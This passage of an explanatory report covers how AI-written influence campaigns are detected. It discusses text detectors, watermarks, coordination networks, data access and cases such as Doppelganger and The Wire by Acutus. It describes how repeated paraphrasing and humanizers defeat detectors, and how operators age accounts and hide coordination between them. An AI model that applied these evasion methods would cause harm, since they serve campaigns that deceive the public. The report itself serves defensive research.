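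Krishna's team proposed that AI companies store everything their models write and search it for passages similar in meaning to a suspect text. They pointed out that the AUROC limit does not apply to this search, because it looks for a stored record and does not depend on human and machine writing being different. AI companies already match public posts to their own records in some investigations.

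The search worked well on long passages. With the false positive rate again at 1%, it found 97.3% of the paraphrases in a store of 15 million passages based on old books, and 80.4% in a store of the same size based on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia figure had been 90.0% with a smaller store, and a popular chatbot would soon produce far more than 15 million passages. The search found less than a quarter of paraphrases when they were only 20 tokens long, and it needed about 50 tokens to work well. It also raises privacy concerns and cannot cover open-weight models.

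Sadasivan's team later found that paraphrasing the same text several times weakened this defence too. Search accuracy fell from 100% to below 60%, and watermark detection fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. The repeated paraphrasing did some damage to the text, but human raters still gave about 70% of the passages a high score for keeping the original content.

Commercial detectors are now far better than DetectGPT at recognising plain AI text, but rewording can still defeat them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram and GPTZero caught fewer than 4% of AI rewrites that had gone through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI text to look human. However, The Decoder's summary of Jabarian and Imas lists only GPTZero and Originality.ai as vulnerable to humanizers, so the result probably depends on the tool and the kind of text.

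### Rare campaigns and false alarms

Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when campaign accounts are rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 accounts belong to a campaign, a detector that catches 90% of them finds 900. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,000, that adds 990 genuine accounts, more than half of all the accounts it flags.

If only 100 of the accounts belonged to a campaign, the same detector would find 90 of them and wrongly flag 999 others. In the original example, the detector would have to cut its false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% for about nine in ten of its flags to be correct.

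Some detectors may be that good on long texts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* tested Pangram on 20,100 web pages from a control period, when AI text should have been almost absent. Pangram flagged only 2 of the pages, while an open detector flagged 1,593. But the researchers gave Pangram up to 750 words of each page, and that rate may not hold for a ten-word reply.

The false positive rate also depends on which verdicts the user counts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors rarely called these essays "AI". Pangram produced many more false positives when the researchers also counted verdicts of "mixed", meaning partly AI. Counting "mixed" verdicts raised GPTZero's false positive rate only slightly, but the rate rose about tenfold when the researchers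 also accepted less confident verdicts. An investigator worried about missing edited campaign posts would be tempted to count "mixed" verdicts.

### Ordinary people write with AI too

The false alarms discussed so far are human texts that a detector mistook for AI. A perfect detector would avoid these mistakes but still flag the many honest users who now write with AI.

Wu's team ran a detector on 995,629 public LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026, and it classified 23.16% of them as AI-generated. It also classified 6.56% of posts from before ChatGPT as AI-generated, and those must be errors. The increase of about 17 percentage points is therefore a better estimate of the share of AI-written posts than 23%, although the detector must also have missed some.

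Heavy users of AI on LinkedIn behaved a little like campaign accounts. The fifth of authors with the highest AI scores posted more often than the fifth with the lowest, and more often asked readers to comment, share or follow. They also had an incentive to keep using AI, since posts with higher AI scores tended to get more reactions and comments than the same author's other posts. Average scores were higher in Brazil, Pakistan and India than in the United States and Britain, which could reflect more use of AI, more detector errors on non-native English, or both. Either way, a platform that treated AI writing as suspicious would flag more people in those countries.

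AI writing has spread to other places where nobody suspects a campaign. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) found that AI writing on Reddit was most common in communities for technical knowledge and social support, and that a small share of users posted much of it. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) classified about 2% of British parliamentary texts from 2026 as AI-generated, and over 6% of Swedish ones from 2025–26. Among texts that predate modern chatbots, its classifier wrongly flagged only one full text in each country.

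Suppose every campaign account in the earlier example uses AI, along with 20% of the genuine ones. A perfect detector of AI writing would flag 1,000 campaign accounts and 19,800 genuine ones, so fewer than 1 in 20 of the flagged accounts would belong to the campaign. Collecting more posts from each account would not help, because the detector would already be right about whether AI wrote them.

Trokhymovych's team says platforms should not use its models to ban accounts automatically, and a person should review any penalty. Dawkins and her co-authors note that AI can help people write clearly in a language they don't know well, and call detection "only one piece of evidence in a broader assessment".

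Human-written text doesn't prove that an account is independent of a campaign either. A detector could correctly label an article by one of Dark Clark's Latin American researchers as human-written without revealing that Russians had paid for it.

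## What does coordination between accounts reveal?

A campaign usually needs several accounts to push the same message, and how those accounts behave can be better evidence than anything they write. Coordination means accounts acting together more closely than independent users would. Investigators can look for it without knowing who or what wrote the posts, so they can use it to expose paid human writers as well as language models. But they need data on many accounts, and some of the groups they find will be fans or activists.

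### Building a network of similar accounts

The standard method comes from *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020). It assumes that genuine users act more or less independently, so a surprising overlap between two accounts needs an explanation. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) still describes a version of that assumption as central to the field.

An investigator first chooses a behaviour that a campaign's accounts might have in common, such as sharing the same link, reposting the same post, writing similar text or posting at the same moment. Pacheco's team chose reposts for a case study about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation that disinformation campaigns targeted during the Syrian civil war. The researchers dropped accounts with fewer than ten reposts, because a handful of actions is too little evidence, and listed the posts that each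 remaining account had reposted.

They then discounted popular posts, since thousands of strangers may repost the same celebrity. The usual weight, TF-IDF, is the number of times an account shared an item multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the item. Among 100,000 accounts, an item that an account shared once has a weight of 0.7 if half of the accounts shared it and 9.9 if only five did.

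The next step compares every pair of accounts, here using cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two accounts' weights for item i. The result is 0 if the accounts shared nothing in common and 1 if they shared the same items in the same proportions. Because the formula multiplies the weights, a match on the rare item above adds about 200 times as much to the top line as a match on the popular one.

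The researchers treated each similarity between two accounts as a tie in a network, kept the strongest 0.5% of ties, and inspected the clusters that remained. One cluster had reposted messages attacking the White Helmets, and another had reposted messages supporting them. The calculation showed that the accounts in each cluster behaved alike, but someone had to read the posts to work out why.

### How often do strangers match by chance?

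An overlap that seems impossible for two particular accounts can be unremarkable in a large collection. Suppose 100,000 accounts each share 20 links, picked at random from 10,000. Any two of them will have 0.04 links in common on average (20 × 20/10,000). The chance that they have exactly k in common is

P(k) = C(20, k) × C(9,980, 20 − k) / C(10,000, 20)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The chance of five or more is about 3 in 10 billion. But 100,000 accounts make about 5 billion pairs, so one or two such pairs should turn up even if nobody is coordinating.

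| Links in common | Chance for one pair | Expected pairs among 100,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 7 in 10,000 | 3.5 million |
| 3 or more | 8 in 1 million | 38,000 |
| 4 or more | 6 in 100 million | 280 |
| 5 or more | 3 in 10 billion | 1.4 |

An investigator who treated three shared links as proof of coordination would accuse tens of thousands of innocent pairs. Links shared by larger groups are much stronger evidence. The chance that any three of the 100,000 accounts would share the same five links is about 1 in a billion.

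Genuine accounts overlap far more than they would if all links were equally popular and people picked them at random. Pacheco's team suggested shuffling the real data many times and checking how often the shuffled accounts match as closely as the real ones. That would give a probability for each tie between accounts, but the team left it for future work and relied on strict cut-offs and manual checks.

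### Testing the method on known campaigns

In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) checked the method against accounts that Twitter had removed for taking part in influence operations and whose posts it had published. The operations came from China, Cuba, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, and Egypt and the UAE, with the last two treated as one source. The researchers compared these accounts with genuine ones that had posted the same hashtags during the same periods.

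They tested five behaviours separately. The table shows the average AUROC (guessing scores 0.5), first with the cut-offs from earlier studies and then with the best cut-offs they could find.

| Shared behaviour | Earlier cut-offs | Best cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Same link | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Same repost | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Same sequence of hashtags | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Fast reposts of the same users | 0.53 | 0.62 |
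| Similar text | 0.47 | 0.52 |

These results are poor, especially since the team chose the best cut-offs already knowing which accounts belonged to the campaigns. One reason is that campaigns coordinate in different ways. The network of shared links included 94% of the Russian campaign accounts but only 44% of the Cuban ones, while the network of shared reposts included 59% of the Russian accounts and 94% of the Cuban ones.

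Luceri and colleagues made two changes that raised the average AUROC substantially, to about 0.83. They linked accounts that matched on any of the five behaviours, and they scored each account by how many others it resembled rather than by its closest match, giving more weight to others that were themselves well connected. A classifier trained on the combined network reached 0.94, and on average 96% of the accounts it flagged were on Twitter's list. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) describes combining behaviours in this way as a recent trend, along with an alternative that keeps each behaviour in a separate layer of the network.

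The test may overstate how well the method works. Twitter did not explain how it had identified the campaign accounts. If it had looked for similar behaviour, the accounts were partly selected for the same behaviour the method detects. The researchers also had every post from the campaign accounts but no more than 100 from each genuine user. The Chinese campaign accounts averaged about 2,700 posts each and the genuine accounts in the same comparison about 46, so the campaign accounts had many more chances to match. The data also end in 2020, before operators had today's language models.

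### Comparing meaning instead of wording

A model can word a message differently for each account, so a search for identical text finds nothing. Pacheco's team expected this in 2020 and suggested looking for the same hashtags in the same order, reasoning that a paraphrase would probably keep them.

A more general solution is to compare meaning. A language model converts each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Data centres are driving up our power bills" and "I'm paying more for electricity because of these server farms" share hardly any words, but their embeddings should be close. Some models do this across languages, so a post can match its translation.

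Close embeddings alone don't show that two accounts are coordinated. In the same example, one sentence could come from a fake account and the other from a resident who has just opened a bill. The embeddings would be equally close if both writers were sincere. Matching wording suggests that people copied from each other or from a common source, but people can reach the same opinion separately.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested how well comparing posts by meaning detects AI-written campaigns. They collected real posts from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, then added fake channels to their copy of the data without posting anything to Telegram. Each day, an AI model wrote ten ordinary posts for each fake channel as cover, plus either one or four posts that pushed an invented claim.

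Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting each worked very well on campaigns with the habit they looked for, and about as well as guessing on the others. Detectors that compared words caught some reworded campaigns. Those that compared meaning separated the fake channels from the real ones almost perfectly when the fake channels made four campaign posts a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

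Detection was much worse on quiet campaigns. With one vague campaign post a day, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one fake channel. AUROC was still 0.94, or 0.87 if each channel had its own writing style.

A rough calculation shows why. For each pair of channels, the detector counts the similar posts and divides by √(nᵢnⱼ), where nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of posts the two channels made. A channel's score is the sum of its five highest pair values. If the detector matches every campaign post and nothing else, a fake channel with 4 campaign posts out of 14 a day scores 5 × 4/14, or about 1.4, while one with 1 out of 11 scores about 0.45. In a week of real data, the median channel scored 0.14, but a tenth of channels scored 0.44 or more with no campaign involved. The fake channels with one campaign post a day were therefore no more alike than news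 channels that relay the same agencies.

Luceri's team had also compared the meaning of posts, but the results were barely better than guessing. Differences in study design probably explain much of the gap between those results and the Telegram detector's. Luceri's team linked two users if even one pair of their posts within a year was similar, and the genuine users in their data had posted the campaigns' own hashtags. The Telegram detector measured how much of two channels' output overlapped within six hours. It was also tested on artificial campaigns, and real ones might be less tidy.

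Antonakaki and Ioannidis then built a simulated Telegram in which a model wrote the ordinary channels' posts as well, and every detector failed. The median ordinary channel scored 6.1, more than 40 times the figure for real ordinary channels, because all the channels reacted to the same news in the same style. The fake channels also published more cover posts in this test, which diluted their campaign posts. One model writing for 100 channels is an extreme case, and people who use AI to write are more varied. Even so, comparing the meaning of posts will become a less reliable way to detect campaigns if chatbots make ordinary posts more alike.

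Many networks still post the same text without rewording it. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) identified 734,173 Chinese-language accounts on X that mostly posted text which several accounts had used and at least one had repeated. They searched an archive of posts from May 2024 to March 2026 that X had classified as Japanese. Before comparing posts, they removed emoji, links, spaces and similar decoration. The most common message appeared in 65.6 million posts, of which only 2,327 matched exactly before this clean-up.

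X had suspended 96.8% of these accounts by the time the researchers checked, compared with 22% of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. This supports the method, although X does not publish why it suspends individual accounts. The content was overwhelmingly non-political, and most reactions in the large reply and repost chains that the researchers could observe came from the coordinated accounts themselves. A search for repeated text can therefore find extensive coordination that has very little political influence.

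### Doppelganger in October 2026

Doppelganger is a Russian influence operation known for copying the websites of real newspapers. The US Justice Department has attributed it to two companies, the Social Design Agency and Structura, acting at the direction of Russia's presidential administration. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes a new wave of activity on X aimed at the American midterms, Israel's election on 27 October and France's presidential election in 2027.

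The wave started with more than 50 "seed" accounts, created on 6 and 7 September, that posed as Israelis and French voters. Each posted once, in one of three rounds between 7 and 9 October, and the posts came in bursts timed to the second. The supposed Israelis claimed that America had betrayed Israel and that Democrats had turned against it. The French posts accused President Macron of funding distant wars while people at home struggled.

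More than 1,000 other accounts then amplified the seed posts by quoting them, without adding any words, in replies to popular posts by politicians, news outlets and sports accounts. Alethea calls the technique "Invisible Ink" because monitoring tools that search for keywords miss replies that contain none. Any one amplifier was fairly slow, with a post roughly every 14 minutes. But five hours after 15 of the French posts appeared, Alethea observed the whole group quoting them about 80 times a minute.

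Comparing text doesn't work on replies that have none, but defenders can look at which posts the accounts quoted. A list of accounts that had quoted the same 15 posts would have exposed the amplifiers, which each posted about 100 times a day. The seed accounts would have been harder to catch with the standard method, which excludes accounts with too few actions, because each had posted only once. Their exact timing and shared set of amplifiers connected them.

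Links in many of the seed posts led through several redirects to fake articles on copies of the Israeli site Walla! and the French publications *Le Parisien* and *Le Point*. Someone had registered the two French domains seven seconds apart in May 2025 and the Israeli one 90 minutes later. Alethea attributed the network to Doppelganger with high confidence because the amplification, redirects, choice of outlets and bulk registration all matched the operation's past behavior. It acknowledges that commercial vendors sell some of these services, which makes any single match weaker evidence.

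Alethea estimates that the amplifiers made at least 150,000 quote-posts. At 80 a minute, that would take about 31 hours, which is possible over three days. But X was already suspending the accounts, and only about 38,000 of the quote-posts were still visible on 10 October, so outsiders can no longer count the rest. The individual seed posts drew little genuine engagement. Alethea still warns of a "durable, reusable infrastructure", though it has a commercial reason to do so because it sells detection services. Other investigators can still check the domain registrations.

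It is unclear how much of this wave was LLM-driven. Alethea identifies one picture, of a Democratic donkey tearing an Israeli flag, as AI-generated, but doesn't say that a model wrote the posts. The method for finding the accounts would be the same either way.

### Linking accounts that left no trace at the AI company

Coordination can also lead an AI company to accounts that never used its models. In the "Tech and Tariffs" case, OpenAI linked the anti-tariff campaign to the accounts spreading the false story about stolen ChatGPT data, based on reposts and on the fact that both groups had quoted the same post from an unrelated, verified user. One of the reposts shared a ChatGPT-written claim that American intelligence agencies had hacked mobile networks.

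Quoting the same post would be weak evidence of coordination if thousands of people had quoted it, so OpenAI checked every account that had. All of them appeared to be fake. They were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers and only a few posts. This manual check serves the same purpose as giving popular items less weight when analyzing a large network. OpenAI still described the link between the groups only as likely.

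OpenAI was more cautious about a third connection. An account in the tariff campaign had posted pictures of the Philippine president, Bongbong Marcos, that accounts from Operation "Nine—emdash Line" had shared earlier. OpenAI said the shared pictures were not enough to establish a link. Anyone can copy a picture, and campaigns with similar politics have reason to post the same ones.

Operators know that platforms look for coordination. According to OpenAI's full report, the data-centre team's document about Facebook discussed how to hide the coordination between the team's accounts from the platform. This conflicts with the document's advice to have the accounts amplify each other, because the interactions that make a post look popular also connect the accounts.

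### Fans, activists and other false positives

Genuine users don't always act independently. Fans of a singer may repost a new video within minutes, and supporters of a cause may paste the same slogan because an organiser asked them to. A share button on a news site can produce thousands of identical posts.

Coordination alone does not show that accounts are deceptive. Pacheco's team searched for matching hashtag sequences around the 2018 American midterms, and the largest group they found on one day had 404 accounts. All had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at President Trump on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. The accounts were certainly coordinated, but probably because people who wanted stricter gun laws had signed up for the app. In another case study, on the 2019 Hong Kong protests, the method found one cluster of accounts sharing pictures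 in favour of the protests and two sharing pictures against them. It could not show whether any of the three was deceptive.

People with a shared interest can post many of the same links without coordinating. Suppose 1,000 activists each pick 20 links at random from the same 500 articles about their cause. Any two of them would share 0.8 links on average, and about 320 pairs would share five or more, compared with only one or two such pairs among 100,000 accounts in the earlier chance calculation. Some of the 320 pairs would also have an account in common and so form small clusters.

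Errors of this kind can fall more heavily on some political groups than on others. In the hardest test on real Telegram data, Antonakaki and Ioannidis set their meaning-based detector to catch 80% of the fake channels. It then wrongly flagged 16.6% of the real ones, including:

- 30% of channels offering alternative views of geopolitics
- 29% of those compiling open-source intelligence
- 27% of those aligned with Iran and its allies
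- 16% of pro-Russian channels
- 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels
- no Israeli channels

Which channels were flagged depended on the detector. During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, the detector that compared words flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%). With so few channels, the exact rates are unreliable. Channels that relayed the same sources or echoed each other were the most likely to be flagged.

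People who believe a campaign's claims can look like members of the campaign. In the simulated Telegram, some ordinary channels repeated a planted claim after seeing it. The detector wrongly flagged about 65 ordinary channels in each of two runs, and 11 of them were channels that had repeated the claim in this way. AI agents further complicate detection. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that they can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without a person directing them.

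Investigators can reduce these errors by requiring more than one kind of match. Two accounts that post similar claims may just agree with each other, but that explanation is less likely if they repeatedly post those claims at the same moments. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a system for finding fake reviews that combines posting times with similarities in AI-written language. A stricter cut-off also helps. Luceri's team found a cut-off at which more than 99% of flagged accounts were on Twitter's list, though it missed more of the campaign accounts. As with text detectors, even a small error rate can mean that most flagged accounts are false alarms when campaign accounts are rare.

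Legitimate communities also vary too much for a fixed detection cut-off to remain reliable. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) found that its classifier was less accurate on legitimate community activity or campaigns that were not in its training data. It presents its results as evidence for human analysts to investigate.

### Who can get the data?

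Comparing every pair of accounts requires posts from many accounts, including ones nobody suspects yet. Platforms have all of these posts, but outside researchers have access to far fewer than when Pacheco and Luceri's teams gathered their data. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, reports that Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, its widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024.

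In the United States, researchers mostly depend on what the platforms choose to offer or sell. X has charged $5,000 a month for one tier of commercial access, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026). Few university teams can pass that cost on to clients, as a security company can.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right of access to data from very large platforms. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that these are platforms that 10% of the EU's population visit each month. In August 2026, the European Commission added Reddit to the list, and ChatGPT as a search engine. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells researchers to ask the platform directly for public data and to consider whether that would be enough before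 applying through a regulator for internal data.

X has been slow to provide even public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million, including €40 million for failings on researchers' access. The Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) says that X will give eligible researchers free access to public data, process applications faster and change its terms to let them collect this data automatically. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 and gave X until January 2027 to carry it out. A board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit the changes.

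Researchers who have permission to use a platform's research tool may still not get useful data. Bekavac and Palmieri set up test accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, recorded every post the platforms showed them, and looked for the same posts in Meta's and TikTok's research tools. Meta's tool left out 49% of the Instagram posts because the accounts that posted them had too few followers. Within weeks, between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts had become unavailable, and the rate was about twice as high for political content.

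These gaps particularly damage research on coordination. Doppelganger and the data-theft group used new accounts with hardly any followers, which a follower threshold would hide. Posts also disappear when a platform removes a campaign, as most of Doppelganger's quote-posts did within days. A researcher who collects data a month later would mostly find the accounts that nobody caught.

Platforms' internal data, such as login records, could help with this. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025) announced the rules for obtaining it, and applications opened that October. By 20 May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had received data, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). One team described its refusal in the DSA Observatory's *If at first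 you don’t succeed* (2026). It applied for TikTok data the day the portal opened and learned about 80 working days later that it had failed five of seven requirements, including proof of independence from commercial interests.

That requirement would probably rule out a vendor such as Alethea. The internal-data rules also cover research into risks within the EU. Researchers could justify studying Doppelganger because it had French targets, but they would find it harder to justify studying a campaign about electricity bills aimed only at Americans.

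## What do accounts, websites and invented people reveal?

Without bulk data from a platform, a researcher can still examine a single account or website. They may learn when the account was created, which country a page's administrators work from, which company hosts a site, and whether a named reporter exists. None of this changes when an operator has a model rewrite every post. But most of these traces also turn up among honest users, so their value as evidence depends on how common they are.

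### New accounts and old names

An operator who needs many accounts at once often creates them in a burst. In the "Tech and Tariffs" case, OpenAI's evidence against the accounts included that they were new and had few followers and posts.

One way to judge such a trace is by its likelihood ratio, the share of campaign accounts that have it divided by the share of genuine accounts that do. Suppose 80% of campaign accounts and 10% of genuine ones are less than three months old, which gives a ratio of 8. If 1 account in 100 belongs to a campaign, the odds that a given account does are 1 to 99 before checking its age. If the account is less than three months old, the odds rise to 8 to 99, a chance of about 7%. A further trace with a ratio of 10 would raise the chance to about 45%.

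Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only if the traces are independent. A new account usually has few followers and few posts because it is new, so the three features that OpenAI listed together provide little more evidence than one alone.

An old account may no longer belong to its original owner, because an operator can buy one and rename it. Facebook shows the former names of many pages and the countries their administrators are in, and X now shows similar details for accounts. OpenAI used page locations as a clue in Trolling Stone. A page that began with recipes and now covers a foreign election deserves a closer look, but businesses also change their names, and emigrants run pages about politics in their home countries. The location shown can also be wrong if the user has a VPN, which routes traffic through another country.

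### How operators keep accounts alive

According to OpenAI, the data-centre team's work reports showed that it aimed for accounts that would last and look credible. In its report on Facebook, the team recommended building trustworthy, everyday personas by posting about lifestyle, current affairs and professional topics. The team also planned to keep backup accounts, and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins.

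The team used some of its personas to pose as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors, and drafted messages to a YouTuber. The messages encouraged a former Chinese police officer living in America to talk about the failures of American policy. A YouTuber who receives such messages can judge the sender by little except their profile, which months of ordinary posts would make more convincing. OpenAI does not say how many of the accounts lasted or whether the YouTuber responded.

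Anthropic linked the platform aimed at Malaysia to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it. The platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts through dashboards that its developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The software made each account look ordinary for a while before using it in a campaign, and tried to stop X from recognising that the accounts were connected.

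Customers of the platform could set how many artificial views a target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account, but this does not show that the prime minister's office ordered them. The platform also used census data and millions of voter records to look for divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its makers presented it as a tool against disinformation and sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

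Ageing an account makes it look less suspicious on its own, but doesn't change its creation date. If an operator creates 1,000 accounts in the same month, those accounts will still share a creation month two years later. An investigator who already has a list of suspected accounts can check for this pattern, but can't learn anything from a single account's date.

Websites also have creation dates. The domain for Malaysia Pulse, the platform's fake news outlet, was registered on 10 May 2026. A YouTube channel linked to the operation posted its only video a few weeks later.

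### Seventy newsrooms and one deployment

Website records were especially useful against the network that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The network consisted of about 70 sites posing as independent local newsrooms, each with its own X account, and more than 250 other X accounts that commented on and spread their articles. The sites published at least 8,913 articles for audiences on six continents.

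Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalists' work. In each request, the operators specified an exact length and three or four links to other pages on the same site, which can raise a site's search ranking. They sometimes had Claude slant one story in opposite political directions for different audiences. They also added politics to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated regions without their original context. A reader who saw only one of the sites would have had trouble noticing any of this.

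A domain's registration date is usually public, even when a privacy service hides the owner. The operators registered their domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, about one a day. Most of the fake X accounts date from June and July, and many of the commenting accounts had AI-generated profile photos. Independent newsrooms in different countries would be unlikely to open in the same summer and attract new commenters at the same time, though a single publisher might launch a chain of local sites that quickly.

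The hosting tied the 70 sites together more firmly, because they shared a single deployment, meaning one installed and running copy of the software behind them. A shared server address alone proves very little, since a hosting company may keep thousands of unrelated customers' sites on one server. The shared deployment let Anthropic connect the sites to one operator account, and Anthropic published the deployment's identifier so that other companies could look for it.

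Even a shared deployment can be innocent, because a web agency may run sites for dozens of clients from one system. The deployment shows who managed the sites, but the fake journalists are better evidence of deception. The operators signed articles with the names of invented people, which made each site look as if it had its own staff.

On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The operators had adjusted the tone for different regions, and many X accounts shared the links. Newspapers that subscribe to the same news agency can also publish the same story within minutes, but they normally credit the agency and don't attribute the text to invented local reporters.

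None of these records identified the customers. The network's politics changed from site to site, and Anthropic concluded that the network supported whoever was paying. Anthropic suspected that one or more customers had a stake in the Congolese conflict, partly because 318 articles were about the DRC and typically supported its government, but those were less than 4% of all the articles. The accounts' followers are somewhat better evidence, since most of the fake personas that followed the network in its first few weeks had ties to the DRC. Anthropic could not confirm who commissioned the work and found no sign that a government directed it.

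### Linked sites with ordinary owners

Many linked websites are unrelated to any covert campaign. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, was tracking over 3,700 AI-generated news domains by August 2026, up from 277 in June 2023, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). Some owners just want a cheap supply of articles. Harrison Dupré's *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (2026) lists the sites of a company that buys news outlets and fills them with AI content.

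Other networks are political but have a known owner. Metric Media operates more than a thousand American news sites, and Columbia Journalism Review calls it a partisan, "pay-for-play" network. Readers may not realise that a site with a local name belongs to it. But common ownership doesn't show that anyone has hidden who is behind the content, so it would be a mistake to count every such network as a covert influence operation.

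Advertising records can help show why someone runs a site. Science Feedback's *Slay News’ Frank Bergman isn’t a real person* investigated an invented writer on a site known for misinformation. The fact-checkers examined the site's domain registration, from October 2021, and the tracking codes in its advertisements. They thought the site might exist to make money from advertising. Tracking codes can identify the account that collects the money, so two sites with the same code probably have closer business ties than two that share a server. However, a shared code can also come from an agency that sells advertisements for several publishers.

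State-run networks can look much like commercial ones in registration records. Domino Theory reports that a French government agency identified 13 fake news sites managed by CGTN, China's international state broadcaster. Graphika had earlier found 11 sites publishing AI summaries and translations of CGTN's material, most of them set up in the first three months of 2025. Such a burst of registrations could equally have come from an advertising agency. The posting times pointed more specifically to CGTN because they matched its own schedule to the minute.

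Euronews (2025) reports that Recorded Future attributed to the Russian network Storm-1516 at least 200 fictional news sites registered between January and September 2025, 141 of which posed as French.

### Checking a think tank's experts

Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute (IBI), a supposed expert community whose website dates from February 2025. The site gave an Israeli street address and listed famous scholars, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. It also published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia and criticised Western countries.

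OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site had linked to its experts between September 2025 and May 2026, and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Some of the copies also named the wrong author. One, about migration, came from the Migration Policy Institute, an American think tank. IBI attributed it to Kate Howell, whom it presented as an expert at that think tank. Her photograph matched one on a 2017 conference page for the real Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry.

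IBI had also taken an article on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor from Cambridge University Press. The author was Yunas Samad, an emeritus professor at Bradford, but the site credited a professor at Nottingham.

OpenAI thought IBI wanted to look legitimate while hiding where the articles came from. When a site repeatedly presents other people's work as its own experts' research, that is hard to put down to carelessness. Carelessness could still explain part of it, since honest websites also republish articles and make mistakes with bylines. One of the migration article's three real authors is called Kate Hooper, so someone may have confused the two Kates.

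This check would have worked even if no one at IBI had used AI, but the copying does not show who was behind the site. The evidence pointing to Russia came from the ChatGPT accounts and from the language of other articles, such as the phrase "Svetofor coalition", which revealed a Slavic original. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented IBI at conferences and in article submissions, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators. They may have known as little as Dark Clark's researchers in Latin America apparently did, so meeting a real representative would not have shown who ran the institute.

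OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three. Its social media posts typically got few views, but the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

### The reporters at The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, received an email from "Michael Chen" of a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Chen wanted comments for an article that already had a title, and offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies. Johnston searched the web and social media but found no such reporter, he writes in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (2026). PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* reports that Chen had contacted the campaign group in February.

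A failed search for Michael Chen is weak evidence that he was invented, because the name is so common. But the site had published 94 articles in less than four months without naming any reporters or editors. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified 69% of the articles as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly AI-generated.

The website's public code included a form for generating story drafts, along with references to an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent". Johnston inferred that Chen was an AI agent that emailed real people for quotes. At least one expert, the Harvard professor Joseph Fuller, had written on LinkedIn that he was pleased to share his thoughts with the site.

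Anyone with a browser could also open the site's record of how it reviewed its articles. An AI system checked the articles' sources, the accuracy of their quotes and their conformity with Associated Press style, among other things, then flagged problems and proposed corrections. This appears to be an automated consistency check, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Recorded Future had not clearly documented in their cases.

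The check rated 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision overall, but the site published them anyway. The median time between resolving an article's first and last problems was 44 seconds, and the site typically published the article 10 seconds later. Someone may have read the articles beforehand, but this left little time for careful corrections.

Johnston's evidence about who ran the site is more circumstantial. Only four posts on X linked to it, and Patrick Hynes had written or reposted two of them. Hynes is president of Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm. One article quoted him without disclosing any connection, and others covered subjects that matched the interests of Novus's clients. Johnston thought more than a third of the articles read like paid advocacy. Plagiarism Today later made the broader claim that almost all of them supported issues and companies that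 Novus represents.

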